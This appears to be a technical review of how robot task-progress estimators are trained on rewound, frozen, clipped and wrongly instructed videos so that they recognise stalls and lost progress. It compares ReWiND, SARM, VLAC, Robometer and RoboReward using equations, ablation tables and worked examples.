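# Training progress estimators on failed, rewound and perturbed trajectories

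## Why estimators trained only on successes misjudge failure

A robot can learn a manipulation task by trial and error. It attempts the task, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its policy, the model that chooses its actions. The simplest reward is 1 when the task is complete and 0 otherwise. In a long task, the robot may try for hours without receiving a 1, and the final result doesn't show which of several hundred actions helped. A progress estimator can give the learning algorithm feedback during the attempt. It takes observations, usually video, and a description of the task, and returns a number from 0 (not begun) to 1 (complete). Engineers also use progress estimators to detect failures during a run and to choose the best of several recorded attempts.

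Most progress estimators learn from demonstrations, which are recordings of successful executions, usually by a human operator steering the arm or by a scripted controller. Demonstrations are plentiful and easy to label, but they contain few mistakes. An estimator trained only on them tends to give rising scores even when an attempt has stalled or is losing progress.

### The time label

Progress estimators differ in their inputs. *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, distinguishes single images, sequences of images and comparisons between two states. The goal can be a sentence, a picture of the finished scene or a whole demonstration. Sequences help because one image can be ambiguous. For example, when a robot has to move several objects, the first pick and the second look almost the same.

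The usual definition of progress comes from *Vision Language Models are In-Context Value Learners* (Ma, Hejna and colleagues, 2024), which prompts general vision-language models (models that take images and text) to judge robot videos. The paper defines progress as a function V(o; g) of an observation o and a goal g, equal to 0 at the start and 1 once the goal holds. In an expert video of T frames, frame t gets the value t/T, the time label. Frame 30 of a 120-frame demonstration therefore gets 0.25, whatever the robot is doing in it.

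Training then means pushing the estimate towards the label. In Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *ReWiND*, the loss on a matching video and instruction is

L = Σₜ (R(o₁…oₜ, z) − t/T)²

where R is the estimator, o₁…oₜ are the frames so far and z is the instruction. An estimate of 0.40 on that thirtieth frame adds 0.15², or 0.0225, to the loss.

Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking Task Progress Through Errors and Recovery*, point out a separate weakness of squared error. If a frame is equally likely to come from a stage at 0.2 or a stage at 0.8, the estimate with the lowest expected squared error is 0.5, which is wrong in both cases. Some estimators instead predict a probability for each of several progress bins. Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Robometer*, use ten bins but then average over them to get a single number, so the final estimate can still be a compromise such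 as 0.5. Changing the loss in this way does not change the label.

The time label is appealing because it takes almost no effort to produce, but choosing T requires some care because operators often leave the camera running after the task is done. Robometer sampled ten trajectories from each data source to find where the task ended.

### Later means further along

In a successful demonstration, task progress and elapsed time increase together, so an estimator can fit the data in two ways. It can score what the robot has achieved, or it can score how late in the video the frame appears to be, judging by the number of frames so far or by how far the arm has travelled along its usual path. Both scores climb from 0 to 1, and adding more clean demonstrations does little to separate them. If anything, the second fits better, because real work comes in jumps and pauses while the label t/T rises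 linearly.

An estimator running live does not know T, so it cannot work out progress exactly from elapsed time when videos differ in length. It can still come close, and there is direct evidence that models take this shortcut when their design permits it. Zhang, Luo and colleagues compared a version of their estimator that attached a position marker to every frame with one that marked only the first. Marking every frame raised the rank correlation between estimate and time on unseen demonstrations from 0.79 to 0.85, but on recorded attempts by partly trained policies it lowered the agreement between the estimator's ranking and the true one from 0.82 to 0.71. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the version with every frame marked was worse at judging failures because it had learned to raise its output regardless of the input.

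Models with no robot training show a similar bias. Ma and colleagues found that a general vision-language model, given frames in order and asked for the percentage complete, tends to return steadily rising values regardless of the quality of the attempt. To counter this, they shuffled the frames. They also gave the model the true first frame as an anchor, because many robot videos are just as plausible played backwards.

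The time label t/T can also be wrong within successful episodes. Qin, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Monotonic Progress*, observe that operators misjudge a grasp, back off and try again. Meanwhile, t/T keeps rising. How often this happens depends heavily on the source of the data. Wang, Niu and colleagues marked errors frame by frame in two datasets in which every episode ends in success. The parcel-handling set had 461 error frames in 1,953 episodes. The bottle-scanning set, which includes runs where a person stepped in to correct a policy, had 22,002 error frames in 1,203 episodes. In a much larger collection of real-robot recordings, Nie, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Event2Reward*, kept about 25,600 successful executions, and about 30% of them contained a pause or a loss of progress. The time label is a fair approximation for clean teleoperated data, but it is wrong often enough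 to matter for successes that a policy produced.

### What a learning policy does to the estimator

A policy in training does things no demonstrator would. It closes the gripper beside the cup, knocks the cup over, hovers, or carries the wrong object to the right place. Small errors compound until the scene is off-distribution, unlike anything in the training set. The two rules now give different scores, because time passes and the arm moves purposefully but the work is not getting done. Nothing in the training data made the estimator more likely to learn the rule that scores achievement.

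An estimator can track progress on successful videos yet fail to rank failures below successes, as one comparison in the ReWiND paper shows. ReWiND trained the Video-Language Critic, an earlier reward model that learns to give later frames higher scores, on 100 successful simulated demonstrations. On successful videos of new tasks, its scores had a rank correlation of 0.62 with time. When it was used to rank failed, nearly successful and successful attempts at those tasks, the correlation was −0.18, slightly worse than chance. The test was small, with two videos of each kind for each of 17 tasks. Another model fine-tuned on the same demonstrations scored 0.55 on the first measure and 0.47 on the second, so learning from successes does not always cause such a large drop.

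The evidence from real robots is broader but harder to attribute to the time label. Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *Position*, which argues that robotics needs more data on bad behaviour, measured how often three reward models ranked pairs of recorded attempts in the same order as human evaluators did. Agreement was 72–77% for picking and placing objects and 52–62% for using tools, compared with 50% for guessing. In one video the robot pours nuts from a cup and spills them beside the plate, and two of the three models keep raising their scores through the spill. However, none of the three was trained only on successes with time labels. One had artificial negatives in its training, and another was a general model with no robot training. Harder tasks are also harder to judge for reasons other than the lack of failures in training.

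Adding failed videos to the training set makes the problem worse if the labels are based on time, because t/T rises through the failure too. Labelling by hand is difficult because the exact values are hard to choose. If a cup slips from the gripper back onto the table, progress has clearly fallen, but it isn't obvious whether the new value should be 0.2 or 0.35.

### Reward shaping and the dropped cup

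How much harm a wrong estimate does depends on how the learning algorithm uses it. In reward shaping, the algorithm adds the discounted change in estimated progress to the task reward at each step:

r = task reward + (γ × next progress − current progress)

The discount factor γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. For example, a robot is lifting a cup towards a shelf, with γ = 0.99 and estimated progress at 0.6, when the cup slips and falls. The task reward for this step is 0, so the robot's total reward depends only on the progress estimate.

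| Estimate after the drop | Calculation | Reward for the step |
|---|---|---|
| Falls to 0.3 | 0.99 × 0.3 − 0.6 | about −0.30 |
| Stays at 0.6 | 0.99 × 0.6 − 0.6 | about −0.006 |
| Follows the clock to 0.7 | 0.99 × 0.7 − 0.6 | about +0.09 |

The first estimator gives the drop a negative reward, the second gives it a reward near zero, and the third gives it a positive reward. A jump of 0.1 assumes a coarse step, such as a chunk of many small motions. With finer steps, the false reward is split into smaller amounts, and discounting can cancel some of them.

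An estimator that misses a loss of progress also gives no credit for recovering it. Suppose the robot picks the cup up again and returns to where it was. The estimator that fell to 0.3 now gives a reward of 0.99 × 0.6 − 0.3, or about +0.29, for the recovery. The one that stayed at 0.6 again gives about −0.006.

Nie, Fan and colleagues take the formula from a 1999 paper by Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell, who proved that shaping of this form does not change which policy is best, so long as the added quantity depends only on the state. Over N steps, the intermediate terms cancel and the discounted sum is γᴺ × final progress − initial progress, so any reward wrongly added midway is subtracted later. This is only limited reassurance, because the theorem does not cover how quickly a robot finds the best policy. In their real-robot tests, Nie and colleagues gave each policy 30 minutes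 of training, and misplaced rewards can use up much of a training period that short.

Not every system uses shaping. ReWiND uses the estimate itself as the reward at every step, plus a bonus for success. The terms no longer cancel as they do with shaping, so an estimator stuck at 0.6 gives the robot a reward of 0.6 for each step it spends beside the fallen cup.

### Setbacks, stalls and recoveries

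The dropped cup is a setback, an interval in which the robot loses progress. A stall is an interval in which the robot acts or waits and progress does not change, as when it repeatedly fails to grab a fork. A recovery is an interval in which the robot regains progress lost in a setback. A negative is any training example whose correct progress is low, flat or falling.

The annotation rules of Nie and colleagues settle several borderline cases. A missed grasp counts as a setback only if the robot was already holding the object. Moving again after a drop does not count as a recovery until the lost state is restored. Waiting that the task requires does not automatically count as a stall. An attempt can also fail without a setback. For example, a robot that carries a cup to a cabinet and then stands there holding it has failed, but it has kept the progress it made.

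### Two ways to score an estimator

Value-order correlation (VOC), which Ma and colleagues introduced, measures how well the order of a successful video's frames by estimated progress matches their order in time. A score of 1 means the two orders are identical, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other. If four successive frames get estimates of 0.1, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.9, the middle two are out of order and the VOC is 0.8.

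VOC was practical because it needs no labels beyond the videos themselves, which let Ma and colleagues test across 50 public robot datasets. But it also rewards the shortcut described above. In *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a control that ignores the video and reports only elapsed time scored a perfect 1.000. Learned estimators can also have a high VOC but detect setbacks poorly.

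The ranking score compares whole attempts. If an estimator's average outputs for three videos of one task are 0.1 for a failure, 0.5 for a near miss and 0.9 for a success, it ranks them correctly and scores 1. If the failure gets 0.6 because the arm moved convincingly, the order of the first two flips. Spearman's rho, which uses differences in rank, drops to 0.5. Kendall's tau, which is the number of correctly ordered pairs minus the number of wrongly ordered pairs, divided by the total, drops to one third. *RynnValue* (2026) reports Kendall's tau on 976 trajectories that include failed, suboptimal and successful attempts. An estimator that only tracks elapsed time gains nothing on such a test if it gives every finished video the same final score.

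The ranking score can also miss errors within a video, since it reduces each video to one number. An estimator can rank the failed video last and still reward the robot at the moment it drops the cup, and reward shaping depends on the estimates at such moments.

### Four sources of negatives

If successes alone cannot separate progress from time, the training set needs examples in which the two part. A practitioner would probably try the sources in order of expense:

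1. **Edited successful videos.** Play part of a demonstration backwards, as ReWiND does, or freeze it, or cut it short. This costs only computation, but every frame still comes from a success, so no spilled nuts or overturned cups ever appear.
2. **Changed instructions.** Keep the video and swap the sentence, so that a clip of a robot closing a drawer carries the instruction to pick up a cup and a progress label of 0. The cost is again close to nothing, though the estimator learns only which task the robot is doing and little about how well.
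3. **Perturbed or simulated attempts.** Add noise to a robot's actions, or make a simulated robot fail on purpose. This takes engineering work and a simulator or robot to run the attempts on, with the added risk that the estimator learns the quirks of the perturbation and misses failures that look different.
4. **Real failures.** Record what policies and operators actually get wrong, and label it. These cost robot hours, possible damage and human attention, and Tian and colleagues add that builders of public datasets have often filtered such recordings out.

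## Rewinding successful videos to imitate lost progress

When a video of a robot lifting a cup runs backwards, the cup goes back down to the table. Rewinding therefore turns a successful demonstration into an example of lost progress. Zhang and colleagues introduced it in ReWiND as a substitute for recorded failures, which operators would have to collect separately and add to every existing dataset. Avoiding new recordings is useful there because ReWiND has only about five demonstrations for each training task in the robot's own environment.

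### Building a rewound clip

Starting from a successful demonstration of T frames, ReWiND does the following:

1. It picks a random split frame i and a random length k.
2. It keeps frames 1 to i in their original order and discards the rest.
3. It appends frames i−1, i−2 and so on, down to i−k.
4. It gives each forward frame the usual target t/T, and gives the t-th appended frame the target (i−t)/T.

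With T = 10, i = 6 and k = 3, the result is a clip of nine frames:

| Position in the clip | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original frame | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Target | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 |

The loss is the squared error over both parts:

L = Σ (t = 1 to i) [R(o₁…oₜ, z) − t/T]² + Σ (t = 1 to k) [R(o₁…oᵢ, oᵢ₋₁…oᵢ₋ₜ, z) − (i−t)/T]²

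In the second sum, the estimator R receives both the forward part and the rewound frames, so its input looks like one continuous attempt that gets 60% of the way and then slips back to 30%.

An estimator that predicts progress only from elapsed time would make no error on the original demonstration. On the rewound video, it would predict about 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 for the last three frames, where the targets are 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3, so its squared errors would add up to 0.04 + 0.16 + 0.36 = 0.56. Since i and k are random, it can't avoid this penalty by learning when the rewind usually starts.

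The targets depend only on which original frame is showing, so frame 5 gets 0.5 whether the clip is playing forward or in reverse. An estimator that looked at each image by itself could therefore fit every rewound clip perfectly. Rewinding penalises an estimator for counting frames, but it does not force the estimator to recognise an accident.

ReWiND rewinds about 80% of its training videos. In a tenth of those, only the last three frames run backwards, which is meant to help with attempts that come close to success. Zhang and colleagues chose these proportions in small early experiments and did little tuning, so other values might work better.

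### Why only the first frame gets a position code

ReWiND's estimator is a transformer, a kind of network that needs extra information to represent the order of its inputs, usually a position code added to each one. A progress estimator needs some information about order, because the same frames could show a push or a pull depending on which came first. But the time label is itself a position, so a code on every frame would nearly reveal the label. ReWiND adds a code to the first frame only. This marks the start of the attempt, and the estimator has to predict progress in later frames mainly from their content.

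This precaution was still needed with rewinding, even though rewinding breaks the link between position and progress. The version with a code on every frame had also trained on rewound clips, yet it was worse at ranking failed attempts. This may be because the rewound part can be at most i−1 frames long, so more than half the frames in every rewound clip belong to the rising part, where position still predicts the target well.

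Even with the code restricted to the first frame, a network might still work out roughly how many frames have passed, because each estimate draws on all the frames up to that point.

### What happened when ReWiND trained without it

Zhang and colleagues measured the effect of rewinding in Meta-World, a simulated benchmark in which a robot arm does short tabletop tasks. They trained the estimator on five demonstrations of each of 20 tasks and about 356,000 trajectories from Open X-Embodiment, a public collection of robot data. They tested it on 17 other tasks that look similar but need different motions, such as closing a door when the training set only shows one being opened.

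For each test task, they trained a policy from scratch and saved attempts from different points in its training. They kept two failures, two near-successes and two successes per task, for a total of 102 videos. They report the ranking score and a reward gap, the average difference in output between neighbouring groups (failure to near-success, and near-success to success).

| Version of ReWiND | Correlation with time, unseen successes | Ranking score | Reward gap |
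|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.41 |
| No rewinding | 0.69 | 0.56 | 0.27 |
| No instruction variants | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.30 |
| No Open X-Embodiment data | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.39 |
| No data from the target environment | 0.77 | 0.18 | 0.08 |
| Position code on every frame | 0.85 | 0.71 | 0.33 |

When the estimator trained without rewound clips, the ranking score fell from 0.82 to 0.56 and the reward gap from 0.41 to 0.27. On the training demonstrations, however, the estimates had a correlation of 1.00 with time either way, so a developer who checked only those demonstrations would have seen no reason to use rewinding.

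The other rows make the result harder to interpret. The instruction variants are a language model's rewordings of each task description and have nothing to do with failure, yet removing them lowered the ranking score to 0.62, nearly as large a drop as removing rewinding caused. Removing rewinding also lowered the correlation with time on successful videos of unseen tasks, from 0.79 to 0.69. If rewinding only taught the estimator about lost progress, it should not help on videos in which no progress is lost. Part of the benefit is probably more general, because any extra variety makes a set of only 100 demonstrations from the target environment harder to memorise.

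The largest drop came from removing those 100 demonstrations from the target environment. That version still trained on rewound videos, but they all came from other robots and scenes. Its ranking score was only 0.18, so rewinding those videos did not make up for the missing demonstrations.

The paper gives one figure for each version, with no spread across repeated training runs, so the difference between 0.56 and 0.62 may be due to chance. The drop from 0.82 is harder to explain that way. A more serious problem is that a ranking score doesn't measure whether the estimate falls when the robot loses progress. In the failed attempt that Zhang and colleagues plot as an example, the arm gets stuck near a button, and an estimator can rank such an attempt correctly just by keeping its output low. Their policy-learning tests don't resolve this, because they use only the standard estimator.

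### Rewinding in SARM

*SARM* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar comparison on a real robot. It trains an estimator to measure the progress of a two-armed robot folding T-shirts and, in a second task, unloading dishes from a rack. The estimator takes nine images at a time: the first frame of the episode and eight more at one-second intervals. During training, SARM appends up to four earlier frames, in reverse order, to the end of each sequence. Like ReWiND, it puts a position code on the first frame only.

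The main difference is in the targets. Folding a shirt can take one minute or three, depending on how crumpled it is, and Chen and colleagues note that a label based on time could give the same flattened shirt any value from 0.2 to 0.8. They had annotators mark where each subtask begins and ends. Each subtask then covers a fixed share of the progress scale, equal to the average share of time it takes across the dataset. For example, if the first two subtasks together take 10% of the time on average and flattening takes 25%, a flattened shirt is always labeled 0.35.

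For each task, Chen and colleagues tested the estimators on 36 attempts by partly and fully trained policies, of which 12 succeeded, 12 partly succeeded and 12 failed. A fixed rule used the progress estimates to classify each attempt as one of these three outcomes. To be classified as a success, for instance, an attempt needed a final estimate above 0.8 and an average above 0.6 over its last third.

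| Estimator | Shirts: correct verdicts out of 36 | Dishes: correct verdicts out of 36 |
|---|---|---|
| SARM | 35 | 30 |
| SARM without rewinding | 30 | 27 |
| ReWiND, trained on the same task | 27 | 28 |

Chen and colleagues report that without rewinding, SARM became too optimistic and failed to recognise regressions. On the shirts, all the extra errors it made without rewinding were on partial successes and failures. On the dishes, rewinding raised the number of correct verdicts on those two groups from 15 to 20 out of 24. It also lowered the number on successes from 12 to 10 out of 12, evidently because teaching an estimator to lower its score can make it do so too readily.

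As with ReWiND, tests on demonstrations did not show the benefit of rewinding. For the shirts, the mean squared error on held-out demonstrations was 0.009 with rewinding and 0.008 without it. For the dishes, it was 0.013 in both cases.

ReWiND also trained on rewound videos here, but with time labels. SARM without rewinding gave three more correct verdicts than ReWiND on the shirts and one fewer on the dishes. The quality of the targets therefore seems to have mattered at least as much as rewinding in the longer task. This is only suggestive, because SARM also has a separate component that recognises the current subtask, and the differences are only a few verdicts out of 36.

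### Swapping two frames

Some estimators take two images and return the change in progress between them. For these, the equivalent of rewinding is to swap the images. VLAC, the subject of *A Vision-Language-Action-Critic Model for Robotic Real-World Reinforcement Learning* (Zhai, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), works in this way. Its label for the change from frame i to a frame Δt steps later is

c = Δt / (T − i)

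This is the share of the remaining work that the robot does between the two frames. In a ten-frame video, going from frame 4 to frame 7 gets 3/6, or 0.5. Swapping the images makes Δt negative, so going from frame 7 to frame 4 gets −3/3, or −1.

VLAC trains on each sampled pair of frames in both orders, and does the same with a pair of neighbouring frames, so backward examples are as common as forward ones. Its training videos, more than 4,000 hours of human and robot activity, all show successful executions, so its negative labels come from the reversed pairs. *Retrieve-then-Steer* (2026), which uses VLAC to select useful segments of a robot's own attempts, also describes these pairs as VLAC's source of negative examples.

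Dividing by the remaining work is awkward for backward steps. Near the end of a video there is little work left, so the formula gives very large losses. In the same ten-frame video, going from frame 9 back to frame 1 gets −8/1, or −8. Tan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Robo-Dopamine*, use a different denominator for each direction. If p is the progress before and q the progress after, the label is

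- (q − p) / (1 − p) when progress rises or stays the same,
- (q − p) / p when progress falls.

A rise from 0.4 to 0.7 again gets 0.5. A fall from 0.7 to 0.4 gets −0.3/0.7, or about −0.43, and a fall from 0.9 to 0.1 gets about −0.89. The label always lies between −1 and 1.

This is useful when the estimator runs live and has to compute progress from a chain of predicted changes. A positive prediction moves progress toward 1 by the predicted fraction of the remaining distance, and a negative prediction moves it toward 0 in the same way. Progress therefore stays between 0 and 1, however many errors the chain contains. Tan and colleagues point out that simply adding up predicted differences doesn't guarantee this.

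Swapping has less evidence behind it than rewinding, because neither paper's comparisons isolate the effect of the swapped pairs. Robo-Dopamine's ablations remove its method of combining several estimates, its reward-shaping formula and its adaptation to each new task. VLAC's comparisons vary model size and whether the model trains on a large set of human videos.

Zhai and colleagues tested VLAC on reversed videos, and on one familiar dataset its estimates correlated with the reversed order at 0.99. This shows that the training worked, but the test applies the same operation as the training, so it is weak evidence of how VLAC handles real setbacks. Their results on RoboFAC, a dataset that includes failed attempts, are more informative. Given one reference demonstration, VLAC classified 35% of steps in failed videos as backward, compared with 20% in successful ones. On the whole it does respond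 to failure, but 20% is a lot for successful videos, even if some of those steps show real hesitation.

### Real drops do not run backwards

The main objection to rewinding is that real accidents happen forwards in time. Liang and colleagues argue that rewound videos teach an estimator to give backward playback a lower score, but footage of a dropped object doesn't run backwards. If the estimator can tell that a clip is running backwards, it can lower its score at the right moments without learning anything about lost progress.

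How easily it can tell depends on the task. *YoCausal* (2026), which tests whether video-generation models understand cause and effect, contrasts a cruising car with a hammer shattering a vase. The reversed car is odd only because time runs the wrong way, whereas the reversed vase also puts the effect before its cause. Other actions look ordinary in reverse. *Learning Spatiotemporal Sensitivity in Video LLMs via Counterfactual Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists many that turn into their opposites, such as opening and closing, inserting and removing, or folding and unfolding. Robot demonstrations include both kinds:

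| Demonstration | What the rewound clip shows | Could a robot really do this? |
|---|---|---|
| Opening a drawer | The gripper pushes the drawer shut | Yes |
| Folding a towel | The gripper unfolds the towel | Yes, more or less |
| Lifting a cup | The gripper lowers the cup and lets go | Yes, but on purpose and more slowly than a slip |
| Dropping a block into a bin | The block jumps out of the bin into the gripper | No |
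| Pouring nuts onto a plate | The nuts fly up into the cup | No |

Rewinding is most convincing for the drawer and the towel, where the reversed clip shows an action that would undo the task. In the last two rows, rewinding gives the estimator an obvious sign that the video is running backwards.

In other clips, reversal changes almost nothing. *Seeing the Arrow of Time in Large Multimodal Models* (2025) trains models to answer questions about videos and rewards them for responding differently when a clip is reversed. It turns that reward off when the two responses should be much the same, as with static or repetitive scenes. ReWiND has no equivalent check, so if a robot waits two seconds for a door to unlock, the rewound wait gets falling progress targets even though the picture hasn't changed.

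Zhang and colleagues accept that some rewound clips are physically implausible. They reply that such clips will never occur in use, so the estimator's scores for them should not affect the policy. But the estimator may learn to match the falling progress targets by detecting nuts that fly upwards, a cue that will be absent when a real robot spills them. Their reply leaves open whether the estimate would still fall without that cue.

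The ablations rule out the most extreme version of the objection, that the estimator learns only to spot backward playback. The failed attempts in the ReWiND and SARM tests all ran forwards, and training on rewound clips still improved the verdicts on both sets. But the improvement could come largely from discouraging the estimator from counting frames. That would stop its score climbing during a stall, but might not be enough for it to detect lost progress.

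In a rewound lift, the gripper and the cup go down together, so the gripper's height predicts the target as well as the cup's height does. In a real slip, the cup falls while the gripper stays where it is, so an estimator that relies on the gripper would be right on every rewound lift but miss the slip. A rewound lift also takes as many frames as the original, with a small decrease at each one, while a real cup can fall between one sampled frame and the next.

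Swapping two frames removes part of the problem, because a pair of still images contains no motion that could look reversed. It doesn't help with the gripper, which is still lower in the earlier image.

A simple experiment could separate these explanations. A robot would lift a cup and lower it again, and in another run it would let the cup slip from the same height. The estimator would score both runs and a rewound video of the lift. If the score fell only on the rewound video, the estimator would be responding to backward playback. If it also fell when the robot lowered the cup but not when the cup slipped, the estimator would probably be tracking the gripper. Zhang and colleagues report no such test.

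The closest available evidence comes from Liang and colleagues, who tested estimators on real-robot videos in which annotators had marked the natural losses of progress. The smaller version of VLAC detected 31% of these losses, the larger version 29%, and the smallest Robo-Dopamine model 40%. When these models predicted a loss, they were right only 12–14% of the time. All three had trained on large numbers of swapped pairs, which were clearly not enough for reliable detection. The swaps alone are not to blame, because Robometer, whose training data include real failed attempts as well as rewound clips, also did poorly. It detected 26% of the losses and was right 18% of the time when it predicted one.

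Even a perfectly convincing rewound clip can only return the scene to an earlier point in the same demonstration, whereas real setbacks often lead to new states. If a cup rolls off the table, for example, no demonstration supplies a target for that state. In one failed attempt in the SARM paper, the robot almost finishes folding a shirt, crumples it, and then puts it in the corner where folded shirts belong. ReWiND gave that final scene a high score, despite being trained on rewound videos.

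## Making stalls, unfinished attempts and wrong-task examples from successful data

A rewound clip always shows the scene changing, and its instruction always matches what the robot was doing. But a robot in training also hovers in place, stops halfway or completes the wrong task. Developers can imitate each of these failures with successful videos by repeating a frame, cutting the video short or changing the instruction.

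Suppose a ten-frame demonstration has the instruction "place the cup on the plate". The gripper closes on the cup in frame 4, carries it across in frames 5 to 8, sets it down in the middle of the plate in frame 9 and moves away in frame 10. Some estimators need a progress target for every frame, while others learn one grade for the whole video. In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) grade videos from 1 (no success) to 5 (perfect completion), and the last column uses their scale.

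| Edit | Frames shown | Instruction | Progress targets | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1–10 | Place the cup on the plate | 0.1 rising to 1.0 | 5 |
| Repeat a frame | 1–6, 6, 6, 6 | Place the cup on the plate | 0.1 rising to 0.6, then 0.6 three more times | 2 |
| Cut early | 1–6 | Place the cup on the plate | 0.1 rising to 0.6 | 2 |
| Cut late | 1–8 | Place the cup on the plate | 0.1 rising to 0.8 | 3 |
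| Change the task | 1–10 | Open the drawer | 0 throughout | 1 |
| Change a detail | 1–10 | Place the cup at the left edge of the plate | Unclear | 4 |

Some of these grades are debatable. After the late cut, for example, the cup hangs just above the plate, and a lenient judge might give it a 4.

### Repeating frames to imitate a stall

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *World Value Models for Robotic Manipulation*, build a progress estimator on a world model, a network that has learned from video how scenes develop over time. Liang and colleagues explain in their survey that it trains on chunks of video whose frames are kept, repeated or reversed, with t/T as the progress scale. With frames 4 to 6 of the cup video, the three treatments could look like this:

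- Keep: frames 4, 5, 6, with targets 0.4, 0.5, 0.6.
- Repeat: frames 4, 4, 4, with targets 0.4, 0.4, 0.4.
- Reverse: frames 6, 5, 4, with targets 0.6, 0.5, 0.4.

Like rewinding, repetition penalises an estimator for counting frames. It also supplies flat targets, which rewinding doesn't.

Wang and colleagues report the best VOC on standard benchmarks and the best results on their own collection of 800 suboptimal trajectories. They compare whole models, and theirs also has an unusual backbone, so the results don't show how much the repeated frames contribute.

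Nie and colleagues use edits of this kind more cautiously. Edited demonstrations help train a separate output of their model, which classifies progress over a short stretch of video as rising, stable or falling. The time labels for the progress estimate come only from successful recordings in which annotators found no stall or setback.

This precaution avoids a conflict between labels. If an operator pauses for a second with the cup in the air, t/T keeps rising through the pause. A frozen clip of the same moment looks almost identical but has flat targets. The main visible difference is that pixel values flicker and the arm trembles slightly in a real recording, while copies of one frame are exactly alike. An estimator can fit both sets of labels by learning that progress stops only when the flicker and trembling stop, and it would then miss every real stall.

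Adding fresh noise and a slight shift to each copy would probably hide this sign, but it wouldn't resolve the contradiction. The developer would also have to remove natural pauses from the time-labelled data or give them flat targets.

A harder problem is that a frozen clip contains no movement, while many real stalls do. For example, the gripper may close on air beside the fork, lift, come down and miss again. In the keep, repeat and reverse recipe, the video plays forwards when the target rises, freezes when it is flat and plays backwards when it falls. An estimator could get all three right by judging only the direction of motion, and it would then reward the failed grasps.

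An estimator can also make the opposite mistake and miss progress that doesn't change the picture. *ProgressCompass* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tests estimators on tasks where the current image isn't enough to judge progress, such as pressing the same button eight times. The scene looks the same after the second press as after the sixth, and in the paper's example the estimator gives all eight presses nearly the same value. A model that learns from frozen clips to treat identical images as equal progress would make the same error, though frozen clips didn't necessarily cause it here.

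### Cutting a video short

Clipping adds little for an estimator that sees only the frames so far and has a target for each one. ReWiND, for instance, already learns that frames 1 to 6 of the cup video should end at 0.6, because its loss includes a term for every shorter version of the video.

Clipping matters much more for a model that grades finished videos. If every training video ends in success, the model can give the top grade regardless of what the video shows. A clipped video keeps the scene and the instruction but lacks the successful ending, so the model has to detect whether, for example, a cup reached the plate.

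The model may also learn to grade by input length if complete attempts are longer than clips. To prevent this, Robometer picks random start and end points in a trajectory and samples a fixed number of frames between them. When the model compares a pair of videos, Liang and colleagues use eight frames for each, so that it can't pick one for being longer.

Lee and colleagues cut each successful video at a few preset fractions of its length, early, in the middle and late. Clips cut at the same fraction can deserve different grades, since at 50% one robot may still be reaching for the cup while another is already holding it over the plate. So they have GPT-5 mini, a general vision-language model, check each proposed grade against a written rubric, and they keep only the clips that pass.

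A clip still differs from a real unfinished attempt in how it ends. The cup video stops while the arm is moving toward the plate and the task is going well. When a policy fails, the attempt often ends with the arm stuck against the table or hovering until time runs out. A model that associates unfinished work with an arm in mid-movement could do well on clips but badly on these real failures.

Late clips are the most useful because they look most like success, but they are also the hardest to label. Zhang and colleagues note that the frames just before and just after a robot places a block can look nearly the same. With the cup, the only difference may be a one-centimetre gap that the camera barely resolves.

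### Pairing a video with the wrong instruction

An estimator trained only on matching pairs can ignore the instruction and score how competent the robot looks. ReWiND discourages this by pairing an instruction with an unrelated video and setting the target to 0 at every frame. This adds a second sum to the loss:

Σₜ R(o′₁…o′ₜ, z)²

Here o′ is the unrelated video and z is the instruction. If the estimator gives 0.7 to the last frame of the cup video when the instruction is to open a drawer, that frame adds 0.49 to the loss.

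Robometer makes the same kind of pair and adds a comparison. It samples two videos with different instructions and keeps one instruction. The video that matches that instruction gets the preference label, and the other gets a progress target of 0. Liang and colleagues credit this sampling with part of Robometer's ability to match unseen videos to the right descriptions. But that test used successful videos of different tasks, which is the same distinction the sampling trains the model to make.

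Random pairing has two weaknesses. Most random pairs are easy, since a model can reject the cup video for "open the drawer" just by detecting that nobody touched a drawer. When a pair is difficult, the target of 0 may be wrong. If the new instruction is "place the cup on the shelf", the first four frames show what the robot should do, because it has to pick up the cup either way. A target of 0 for those frames penalises the estimator for scoring a useful grasp as progress.

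### How RoboReward writes near misses

RoboReward addresses both weaknesses by generating instructions that the video would partly satisfy. Most of its videos come from Open X-Embodiment, with at most 1,200 episodes from each of its component datasets. These are all demonstrations, so with their original instructions they get a 5. A small language model first corrects spelling and grammar, and the pipeline then does the following:

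1. GPT-5 mini looks at one frame per second and describes the scene, the robot's actions and the final state.
2. It plans four different ways in which the same video could fall short, one for each grade from 1 to 4.
3. A small text-only model, Qwen3 4B, writes one command per grade, from 1 upwards, with the earlier commands in view.
4. GPT-5 mini checks the set. If the grades are inconsistent with the video or with each other, the pipeline generates a new set.

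The prompts are meant to prevent trivial negatives. A command may mention only visible objects, and the starting scene must not already satisfy it. The command can't be an easier version of the original task, because the video would then deserve full marks. For grades 3 and 4, it must name the same main object as the original.

The grades depend only on how the scene ends:

| Grade | Meaning | Example instruction for the cup video |
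|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing relevant to the goal has changed | Open the drawer |
| 2 | A small change, far from enough | Stack the cup and the bowl on the shelf |
| 3 | Good progress, but a major requirement or several requirements missed | Place the cup in the bowl |
| 4 | Right object and place, one minor requirement missed | Place the cup at the left edge of the plate |
| 5 | All requirements met | Place the cup on the plate |

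ReWiND's rule would give "place the cup in the bowl" a 0 if it were drawn as a mismatched instruction. RoboReward's scale gives it the middle grade because the robot moved the right object.

Lee and colleagues chose five grades after a test in simulation, where policies learned about as quickly from five grades as from a continuous progress score, and faster than from a learned success-or-failure label. Five grades are also easier for people to assign consistently.

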